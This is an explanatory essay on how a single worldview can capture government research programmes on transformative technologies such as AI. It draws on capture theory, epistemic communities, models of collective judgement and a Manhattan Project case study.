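# Ideological diversity in government research programmes on transformative technology, and the risk of capture by a single worldview

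## What does it mean for one worldview to capture a research programme?

Two anonymous sources told VentureBeat in 2024 that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, had threatened to resign over a prospective colleague's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The staff feared that these ties could compromise the objectivity of the country's new AI Safety Institute.

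Governments run research programmes on transformative technologies, which people expect to change society as much as nuclear weapons, genetic engineering or advanced AI. Few people have the expertise to staff these programmes, and those who do may share many beliefs beyond the science. Ideological diversity is the variety of worldviews among the people who shape a programme. Capture by a worldview is the opposite extreme, in which one community's assumptions determine the programme's questions, staff and conclusions, and outsiders' objections can no longer change them. Most programmes fall somewhere in between, and much of the difficulty in studying them is telling capture from ordinary influence.

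### Worldviews and kinds of diversity

A worldview is a connected set of beliefs about facts, values and priorities that a community shares and uses to decide which problems matter. For example, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotyped camps in research on the risks of AI, labelled Ethics and Alignment. The camps disagree about the facts. Alignment researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents beyond human control, while Ethics researchers rate the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future. They also hold different values, since Alignment's agenda is mainly utilitarian and counts future generations, while Ethics gives special weight to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. As a result, Alignment prioritises technical work on control, and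 Ethics prioritises remedies for discrimination and other present harms. Some parts of a worldview can also change while others stay the same. An egalitarian who became convinced that uncontrollable agents were coming would have good reason to change priorities without changing values.

Bristow and colleagues describe the two camps to show that the division is too simple. Many researchers hold some beliefs from each camp and others fit neither, so sorting everyone into two groups hides the people whose views cut across them. Appointing one member from each camp therefore does not make a programme ideologically diverse.

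A panel can vary in discipline, nationality, sex and race and still hold a single worldview. It might consist of a physicist, an economist, a lawyer and a philosopher, two men and two women from four countries, who all believe that preventing human extinction outranks every other public aim. Its members would then share one opinion about what to study. Three male physicists from the same university, by contrast, may disagree about whether to build a weapon at all.

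In practice, these kinds of variety often go together. Critics from the Ethics side say that Alignment consists predominantly of highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, and that this uniformity gives it blind spots. Bristow and colleagues accept that differences in background may explain some of the difference in values. That is a reason to investigate what people believe, but counting their degrees and nationalities is no substitute for doing so.

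### From captured regulators to captured ideas

The word "capture" comes from the study of economic regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He argued that the oil industry preferred the quota to $2.5 billion in cash, which would have been worth as much to it, because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because it protects existing firms.

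The usual explanation for capture by industries is that a few firms gain enough to organise, while the losses are spread across millions of consumers who each lose too little to do the same. But Stigler asked more broadly when an industry, or any "other group of like-minded people", can use the state for its purposes. A community of researchers can be such a group, even if it wants the state's attention to a problem rather than a higher oil price.

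Stigler's rule is too strong as he stated it. A ProMarket assessment fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom 2013) found little solid evidence in the research literature for capture by material interest, and noted that diffuse interests often do well while concentrated ones sometimes lose badly. Stigler's account also explains little when no money changes hands and officials sincerely believe they are serving the public.

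The legal scholar James Kwak (2014) tried to fill that gap in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, which set out to explain why US regulators had so often sided with the banks in the two decades around the crisis. He proposed three channels of influence besides payment and argument. The first is identity, because regulators lean towards the positions of people they see as part of their own group. The second is status, which makes the views of the rich, the eminent or the clever more attractive than their arguments warrant. The third is relationships, since people listen to those they meet socially. Kwak tells of a bank executive in 2010 who introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor from the new consumer protection bureau. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but in fact worked for the agency that regulated the bank.

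Kwak's evidence for these channels comes largely from experiments. People sorted into groups at random or by some trivial attribute give more money to members of their own group and punish them less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. In another experiment, people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were in effect random. These results establish that group membership and prestige can change behaviour without any argument, but not how far they affect a professional's judgement about bank capital, still less about reactor design.

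Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part had been distinguishing it from "plain old ideology", and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. Engstrom raised the deeper objection that capture without material interest begins to resemble the marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win and others do not. This is a serious difficulty for a research programme, where better ideas ought to win. If most experts hold a view because the evidence favours it, calling them captured is insulting and does not explain why they agree. A useful definition of capture must therefore rest on something other than the fact that one side prevailed.

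### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a more neutral term, "epistemic community", for a group of experts whose ideas prevail. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from several disciplines and backgrounds, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy aim. The imaginary panel above, whose members differ in training but share an outlook, would fit this definition if they also shared beliefs about causes and standards for judging claims.

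Haas attributed the influence of such communities to uncertainty. Officials facing a problem they do not understand, often after a shock has shown that the old routines no longer work, turn to specialists. The specialists give them an interpretation informed by the community's broader worldview, rather than guesswork or raw data. If members of the community then take up posts in ministries and secretariats, they can make their influence permanent.

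Transformative technology is unusually open to this process, because officials have so little experience to check the advice against. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the idea and practice of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community. No nuclear war had occurred under the conditions that leaders feared, so their expectations of such a war, and of how to control it, rested on the community's theories and models. Yet few people would call arms control a disaster. Haas and his colleagues studied epistemic communities chiefly as a help to international cooperation, for example on the ozone layer, and he warned against exaggerating their power. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists' influence was small and short-lived, and scientists inside government often disagreed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty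 Years Later*, adds that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists. Officials, lawyers and philosophers can also form such networks and shape programmes.

### Where a worldview enters a programme

A single worldview can capture a research programme as early as when the problem is defined. In several of the cases in Haas's volume, on nuclear arms control, whaling, trade in services and the ozone layer, experts framed the issue before governments began to bargain, and so favoured some outcomes and shut out others. A programme set up to find the fastest route to a weapon will not study whether anyone needs the weapon, even if nobody suppresses the question, because answering it was never one of the programme's tasks.

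Stigler's point about entry applies with little change to hiring and funding. He remarked in passing that the leading American universities had found no method of excluding other claimants from federal research money. A community whose members write the job descriptions or decide which proposals deserve a grant has such a method. They may use it in good faith, because people who share their assumptions will seem to them better informed. Peer review can then reinforce the selection, because reviewers apply the standards of validity that Haas listed among the things an epistemic community shares. For example, a reviewer who regards formal models as speculation will approve different papers from one who regards case histories as anecdote.

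A programme's assumptions also reach ministers through the advice it gives them. A minister usually sees a summary, in which someone has already chosen the options and decided how much doubt to report. How much evidence to demand before acting depends partly on how bad each possible error would be, which is a value judgement. Finally, the programme's assumptions can shape decisions about whether to deploy a result, publish it, keep it secret or abandon it. The people who built a technology may have a strong influence on these decisions without any special competence to make them.

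Engstrom argues that capture should worry people more as decisions become smaller. A US agency writing a general rule must follow procedures that let outsiders see the proposal and comment on it, but much less is visible when the agency settles a single case or decides not to enforce. By the same reasoning, a run of individual appointments and grants may be a better place to look for capture than a programme's published strategy.

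### Inside, above and around

One worldview can come to dominate a research programme through a community inside it. A well-documented case from economics is the International Monetary Fund, which monitors the world's economies. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011) examined why the Fund had failed to see the dangers building up before the crisis of 2007. The causes it found included a high degree of groupthink, "intellectual capture" and a general belief that a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely. According to VoxEU, the Fund's economists shared similar backgrounds and were unreceptive to contrary views.

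A government can produce the same uniformity through the mandate it sets for a programme. Kwak notes that before 2010 no US banking regulator had consumer protection as its primary mandate, so people rarely became bank regulators in order to protect consumers. Few consumer advocates had reason to apply, so nobody needed to screen them out. Governments can also act more directly, by choosing a programme's leaders or dismissing its critics.

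The industry around a research programme may supply its staff, data and equipment. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president by letter not to seek the abolition of the railroads' new regulator, because such a commission would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it is only a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter, and gives no evidence that the commission did what he expected.

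The remedy depends on where the dominance comes from. Hiring new staff will change little if the mandate dictates the conclusions, and even a new mandate may not help much if industry trains every qualified candidate. Engstrom also asks who would decide in place of a captured agency, a question that critics tend to skip. Legislative committees have interests of their own, and he points to how often Iowans sit on the agriculture committees.

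### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss complain that people diagnose capture far too easily, often from nothing more than the fact that somebody benefited. They ask for three things before anyone makes the charge: an account of the public interest that critics could in principle show to be false, a shift in policy away from it, and deliberate action by the special interest that plausibly caused a good part of the shift. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition exceptionally demanding, and notes their own admission that probably no case meets it without controversy. Research on transformative technology makes the first requirement harder still, since the public interest is often the very thing in dispute. It helps to ask about the way a programme works as well as about whether its conclusions were right:

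1. Is one view over-represented compared with the pool of qualified people?
2. Does that change what the programme produces?
3. Do objections get a hearing, and can they alter decisions?
4. Can someone reverse the dominance?

The comparison in the first question is with people able to do the work, not with the general public. Almost every qualified geologist accepts plate tectonics, so an earthquake programme that employs only people who accept it is not captured. A small team can also be lopsided by chance. If 30 per cent of a large qualified pool hold some view, a team of ten drawn at random will include six or more of them about one time in twenty. A lopsided team is therefore only a reason to look further, particularly as the community may have trained or funded much of the pool.

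The effects of capture on a programme's output are harder to establish, because this requires comparison with a programme that never existed. Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011) reports a second evaluation at the Fund, in which academics and national authorities said that its research tended to reach predetermined conclusions. Such outside opinion does not prove that it did, but it gives an investigator something definite to check, such as whether the Fund's papers ever reached an unwelcome result.

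Letting people object is worth little if their objections cannot change anything. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, proposed to exempt those banks from more state laws and received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the plan. The agency made some changes but kept the central proposal. Kwak's account shows that people could object without changing the main decision, but not whether the agency was wrong. An agency may have good reasons to reject objections, and giving a poorly supported view equal standing just for variety would be false balance. The useful evidence is whether officials, in their reply, answered the strongest objection and could name any finding that would have changed their minds.

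Capture differs from influence in being hard to reverse. A dominant group that outsiders can still outvote, replace or refute has only influence. Once its members control appointments, grants and the standards of review all at once, its critics may be unable to win even when they are right. Few programmes will be wholly captured or wholly free of capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, meaning that undue influence makes them less useful than they could be but still better than nothing. They suspect that strong capture, which does more harm than good, is far less common. If research programmes follow the same pattern, evidence of capture will more often be a reason to repair a programme than to close it.

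## Why might a programme run by one worldview go wrong?

If a community's beliefs are correct, a programme whose staff all hold them will waste less time than a mixed one. The case against relying on a single worldview is that it may be impossible to be sure the beliefs are correct, and that people who never accepted them also have claims to consider.

### Shared mistakes

Averaging several people's estimates usually works better than asking one person, because some guess too high and others too low. Grim, Singer and colleagues explain in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* that if a few members of a crowd know the answer and the rest guess at random, the random guesses tend to cancel out, leaving the knowledge of the few. This works only if people's errors are largely independent. People with the same training and assumptions tend to err in the same direction (correlated error), so averaging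 their estimates corrects little.

The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that n judges are equally accurate and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. A value of 0 means that one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 means that they all make the same error. If one judge's error has variance σ², the average of all n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

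m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A programme that employs twenty judges with a correlation of 0.5 gets the accuracy of about 1.9 independent judges (m = 20/10.5). Hiring another eighty from the same community would raise m only to 1.98, and no number of them could raise it above 2.

Suppose instead that ten of the twenty come from a second community, equally accurate, whose errors correlate at 0.5 with each other but not with those of the first. The panel is then equivalent to 3.6 independent judges. Adding one independent outsider to the original twenty raises the figure only from 1.9 to 2.1 if everyone has an equal vote. It rises to 2.9 if the person reading the advice counts the twenty as roughly two independent judges and weights the outsider accordingly.

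Experts often share an error because they share an argument. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of an accident at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would make the chance of an accident one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw. Their test case was the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If twenty physicists recheck such a calculation, they may catch an arithmetic error, but if they all accept the theory, their check does little to rule out an error in the theory itself.

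The formula applies to equally accurate judges, but outsiders may know much less. Independence can make up for a good deal of ignorance, since twenty fully independent judges would match the uniform panel even if their typical error were three times as large. But averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, and people who know little about a subject often share a misconception. Agreement among experts isn't enough to estimate ρ, because experts who have all found the right answer also agree. Estimating it requires past predictions with known outcomes, and a programme on an unprecedented technology has hardly any.

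### Putting everyone on the best method

A community can also go wrong without misjudging the evidence. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that what is reasonable for each scientist may be bad for science as a whole. If everyone works on the most promising method and that method fails, nobody has been working on an alternative.

In an invented example, a programme has ten scientists and two methods. The first method succeeds with probability 0.6·n/(n + 2) if n people work on it, and the second with probability 0.4·n/(n + 2), independently of the first. Each extra person raises a method's chance of success by less than the one before.

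| People on first and second method | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first method is better at every level of staffing, but the best plan assigns four of the ten people to the second. Moving even one person to the second method raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.56.

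Kitcher thought that ambition might produce such a split without anyone planning it. Suppose that everyone on a successful method shares the credit equally. With all ten on the first method, each can expect 0.05 of the credit. Someone who moves alone to the second can expect 0.13, more than twice as much. People gain by moving until seven are on the first method and three are on the second. The chance of success is then 0.59, almost the best available. A programme that gives credit only for work on the approved method removes the incentive to move.

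This argument supports using a variety of methods, which a programme with a single worldview can also do, because its director can order four people to work on the second method. But the director has to estimate that method's prospects, and will probably use the community's own estimate. Suppose the community puts the figure for the second method at 0.05 instead of 0.4. On that estimate, a six–four split would lower the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.47, so the director sensibly leaves everyone where they are. If the true figure is 0.4, the programme has given up a ten-percentage-point increase in its chance of success. The opposite mistake, splitting the staff when the second method is nearly hopeless, lowers that chance by three points. These numbers depend on the example, and with many hopeless alternatives the losses from trying them all would add up.

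Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, modelled how scientists' choices of method change over time in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). The scientists in his model repeatedly choose whichever of two methods currently looks better, and learn from their own results and those of colleagues. If early results happen to make the better method look worse and everyone hears of them, all the scientists may drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's example was research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers neglected the bacterial explanation for decades, although it was right.

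In the model, a group kept using both methods for longer if its members heard from fewer colleagues or started with stubborn beliefs. When both conditions held, the group failed to settle on the better method. Zollman therefore recommended diversity that lasts long enough for evidence to accumulate and then ends in agreement. It is uncertain how often this matters. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran a model of this kind and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was especially hard.

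It also matters whether the variety is within groups or between them. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated networks of people with different abilities and different knowledge. Mixing people with different abilities worked best over any period, but grouping people with similar knowledge worked best in the long run, because each group preserved knowledge that the others lacked. If real research works the same way, a country with several internally uniform laboratories may lose little as long as they differ from one another, but a government with only one programme lacks that protection.

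### How much evidence is enough

Worldviews include values as well as beliefs about facts. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists rely on values when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis, though many scientists would say that values have no place in that decision. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we need stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before testing the bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

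Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In the simplest case, let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from missing a real danger. Acting is worthwhile when p is greater than F/(F + M). Someone who thinks the two errors equally bad will act only when the danger is more likely than not, while someone who thinks a miss 99 times worse will act once the probability exceeds 1 per cent. If both estimate the probability at 10 per cent, they will give opposite advice even though they agree on the facts.

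Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report the probability and leave the decision, with its values, to someone else. This division of labour is attractive for a government programme because ministers answer to voters and scientists do not. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a claim about what the probability is. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found such judgements much earlier in the work. She described studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which tumours were malignant. Counting the doubtful tumours risks overstating the danger, and leaving them out risks understating it. The probability that reaches a minister therefore already depends on many such choices. Douglas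 thought that values may affect how much evidence scientists demand, but may never replace evidence.

A recent dispute over AI regulation is also about how much evidence to require before acting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked for an approach grounded in "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that too high a standard makes governments neglect harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. Casper and colleagues want regulators to begin with rules that produce evidence, while their opponents worry about the consequences of acting on speculation. If a programme's staff all took the same side, they could write a competent report without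 noticing that they had chosen a standard of evidence. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that different levels of acceptable uncertainty may help explain why researchers on present and future harms of AI disagree.

If values can't be removed, critics can at least expose them. The philosopher Helen Longino held that a community's knowledge deserves to count as objective to the extent that criticism can change it. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she set four conditions:

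1. There are recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. The community takes up criticism, so that its beliefs change over time in response.
3. Critics and defenders can appeal to shared public standards.
4. Intellectual authority is equal but tempered: everyone gets a hearing on the merits, while differences in knowledge still count.

A programme with one worldview may meet the first condition but fail the second, because its members share the assumptions that most need criticism and rarely think to question them.

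Longino's conditions are hardest to meet where worldviews differ most. The third requires shared standards, but Stix and Maas note that AI researchers may disagree about which kinds of data or argument can establish a risk. If a critic rejects the programme's standards, the two sides can always dispute whether the programme ignored the criticism or had nothing to take up. People who want delay can also exploit the requirement to respond to criticism. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. Longino's fourth condition lets a community give such critics less weight, but the community has to judge who they are, and the leaders of a captured programme will be tempted to treat honest opponents the same way.

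### Who has a say

Even if a programme avoided all these mistakes, people who had to live with its risks could still complain that nobody had asked them. Cremer and Kemp (2021) made this complaint in *Democratising Risk* about the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent loss). Both worked in the field, at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge.

"Democratising Risk" argues that the most influential approach to studying existential risk, which it calls techno-utopian, combines three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanism sees value in moving beyond the present human form. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy lives improves it. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run. These beliefs affect what counts as a risk.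 The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would fall into the same category as one that died in a nuclear war, although many people would see no catastrophe in the first case.

Remedies also depend on values. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord rates AI as the largest source of existential risk in the coming century. Cremer and Kemp observe that he recommends research on making advanced AI safe, but doesn't recommend delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They suspect that this reflects an assumption that technology can't be stopped, or a wish to have it. Someone who held neither might prefer a moratorium. They conclude that a small and unrepresentative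 group shouldn't decide which risks everyone takes. They recommend that researchers study the likelihood of catastrophes separately from the ethics of the far future, that the field recruit people with other values, and that ordinary citizens deliberate on its policy proposals and approve them.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the techno-utopian approach is unrepresentative. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how much of the wider public would accept transhumanist ideas, and they call for more surveys. They also describe the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, so a given researcher may hold only part of it.

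Cremer and Kemp argue that the field of existential risk already had political influence, in answer to the objection that its scholars only explore ideas and don't decide anything. A report by the UN secretary-general had mentioned existential risks, Boris Johnson had referred to Ord while British prime minister, and a think-tank was passing the field's advice to the UK government.

The other reply is that a definition can stay neutral. Ord refers only to humanity's "potential", and proposes making the world safe before discussing what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp respond that people must decide what counts as a dystopia before they can guard against one.

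A reply that is harder to answer is that legitimacy depends on who makes the decision. An elected government may employ specialists with unusual beliefs, as it employs generals, and voters can remove the government if they dislike the result. This argument is persuasive if ministers have real alternatives to choose from, but much weaker if the specialists have already framed the problem, as experts did in several of the cases Haas collected. Longtermists can add that future people also bear the risk but cannot vote, so a vote leaves out most of those affected. Citizens' assemblies may also be too cautious. Cremer and Kemp count public caution as a safeguard, but mention complaints that it has held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

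### Does diversity beat ability?

Cremer and Kemp also use a famous result by Lu Hong and Scott Page to argue that democracy would improve the field's judgement. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page reported that a randomly selected team did better than a team of the best individual performers. Page later wrote that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

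The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, of which exactly one is best. A problem solver is a rule that moves from any starting solution to one at least as good and then stops. The theorem assumes that:

- every solver sometimes stops short of the best solution;
- wherever the group stands, short of the best solution, some solver will move on;
- one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

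By the theorem, if solvers are drawn at random with repeats allowed, then with probability one there are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the N₁ individually best of N randomly drawn solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have the same value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the whole group can do no better than its best member. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson argued that the repaired version is trivial. She illustrated it with six solvers, one for each face of a die. If the die is thrown fifty times, the resulting group will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always find the best solution. If it is thrown 10,000 times and the best fifty are picked, they will almost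 certainly all be copies of the single best solver. The first group does better because it contains every solver, while the copies all get stuck in the same places. Real job applicants aren't copies of one another, so the result doesn't help an employer decide whom to hire.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which its defenders consider the better evidence. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They placed 2,000 solutions in a ring and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver had three step lengths and moved whenever one of them led to a higher value. When a solver got stuck, the next took over. Groups of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best solvers, and did better in 97.6 per cent of runs. The best solvers tended to use the same step lengths, so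 they got stuck in the same places.

Thompson had obtained a similar result but attributed it to randomness, because the most diverse groups she could build did worse than a typical random one. Grim and colleagues built maximally diverse groups that beat random ones. The results probably differ because the two tests measured diversity differently. Thompson, like Hong and Page, compared step lengths position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 counted as completely different. Grim and colleagues avoided repeating numbers, which gave the group more steps to try. They also cite replies by Page (2015) and Kuehn (2017), and conclude that Page easily repaired the theorem and that Kuehn showed Thompson's other points do little to undermine its use in political theory.

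But the "best" solvers in the simulation were mostly lucky. When Grim and colleagues tested the same solvers on a second random ring, their scores on the two rings had a correlation of only 0.16. Real expertise carries over from one problem to the next, so they made neighbouring solutions more alike, which meant that a good solution was a clue to others nearby. With even slight smoothing the correlation rose to 0.89, and with somewhat more smoothing the group of best performers narrowly beat the random group. Giving solvers a wider choice of step lengths put the random group ahead again. When all members searched at once and then continued from the best result, mixed groups beat both, and those with three or four experts out of nine did best.

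*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further, revising the assumptions to make what it presents as a fair comparison and deriving the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. The defensible lesson is only that a group of experts who all search in the same way can gain from a few people who search differently.

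Even that lesson concerns methods. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, Hong and Page meant differences in how people represent and attack a problem, not necessarily differences of identity. More importantly, every solver in the model ranks solutions the same way, and they differ only in where they look. People with different worldviews may disagree about which solutions are better. If one member of a team moves towards a faster reactor and the next moves back towards a safer one, the team can keep switching between the two without anyone getting stuck. The result may support Cremer and Kemp on questions such as how a pandemic could spread, but it can't show that a diverse assembly would choose the right future.

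People who disagree about goals can sometimes still agree on what to do. Stix and Maas propose that researchers on present and future harms of AI borrow the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which the parties agree on a practical measure without settling their reasons for it. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They recommend such agreements partly because policymakers may treat an openly divided field as a set of interest groups and listen to none of them. Such an agreement could cover a safety test that both sides want for different reasons, but it could not settle whether to build the technology in the first place.

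## How varied were the views inside the wartime atomic project, and did the variety matter?

The people who built the first atomic bombs disagreed about a great deal, though most of them accepted that Germany must not get one first. The Manhattan Project, the US government's wartime bomb programme, employed Communists, a veteran of the war against the Bolsheviks, refugees and career soldiers. By July 1945 some of its scientists were petitioning the president to restrict the use of the bomb.

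### Who worked on the bomb

At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom built or ran plants without knowing what the plants were for. Many of its leading scientists had come from Europe. Enrico Fermi had left fascist Italy, and James Franck and Hans Bethe had left Germany when its government drove Jewish scientists out of the universities. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller were Hungarians who had worked in Germany.

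The project's scientists varied as much in their politics as in their origins. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, had supported left-wing causes in the 1930s. His brother Frank, another physicist on the project, had belonged to the Communist Party. The mathematician John von Neumann detested communism and later favoured a very hard line against the Soviet Union. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work at Los Alamos, had fought for the White Army in the Russian civil war. Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist, worked on the theory of the device that used Kistiakowsky's explosives.

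General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who commanded the project, had previously supervised the building of the Pentagon. A wartime committee looking for an engineer for Los Alamos judged Commander William Parsons, a naval officer, the best candidate, according to minutes in the National Security Archive. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and other large firms ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Some scientists complained that DuPont was both a contractor and an adviser to the War Department, and that it had too few engineers who knew enough theory to follow up the scientists' ideas.

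Few people on the project believed that nobody should build such a weapon, because those who did had little reason to join. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, refused an invitation to work with the British team. The project's purpose narrowed the range of opinion before any security screening, much as the mandate of the US banking regulators had discouraged consumer advocates from applying.

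### Why Groves cleared Oppenheimer

In the summer of 1943 Oppenheimer was already running Los Alamos but still lacked full security clearance. Army security officers knew that his wife, his brother and a former fiancée had been Communists, and they did not want him there. On 15 July Groves told them to clear him. He repeated the order in writing on 20 July, telling them to grant the clearance without delay, regardless of what they knew about him, and calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project".

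Groves did not particularly value variety of opinion. He was far harsher with Szilard than with Oppenheimer, although Szilard was not a Communist and had only criticised the way the army ran the project. In 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, refused to sign it. Groves then kept Szilard under surveillance (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*), although the head of Szilard's laboratory found him useful. Groves seems to have judged people by whether he could replace them and whether they would help to finish the bomb. By that standard he could tolerate Oppenheimer's past more easily than Szilard's objections. Oppenheimer lost this protection after the war, and in 1954 the government withdrew his clearance after a hearing on many of the associations that Groves had tolerated.

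### What tolerance cost

At least two physicists at Los Alamos gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the following year. He reached Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944, and in 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which used implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction runs away. Theodore Hall arrived from Harvard at eighteen and approached Soviet agents in October 1944. He later explained that he had feared the consequences of an American monopoly on the bomb. Neither man knew about the other, so Moscow could check their reports against each other.

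The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimated that espionage saved the programme one to two years, and that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Spies supplied a working design, which spared the scientists some false starts, but a shortage of uranium still held the programme back for years.

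A rule against employing anyone with Communist associations would have been a crude defence against espionage. It would have excluded Oppenheimer, though most historians who have studied the evidence do not think he was a spy. It should have excluded Fuchs, but the Americans relied on British assurances about him, and British officials had discounted reports of his politics. It might well have missed Hall, who was too young to have much of a record. The espionage happened because the project employed people whom nobody could fully check, and Groves's decision about Oppenheimer did not cause it.

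### Why Chicago argued more than Los Alamos

Groves's main protection against spies was compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what they needed for their own jobs. It separated the project's sites from one another and, at most sites, separated the groups within them. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across the whole laboratory. In return, they lived on an isolated plateau where censors read their post. This openness sped up the design of the bomb but gave Fuchs and Hall more to report.

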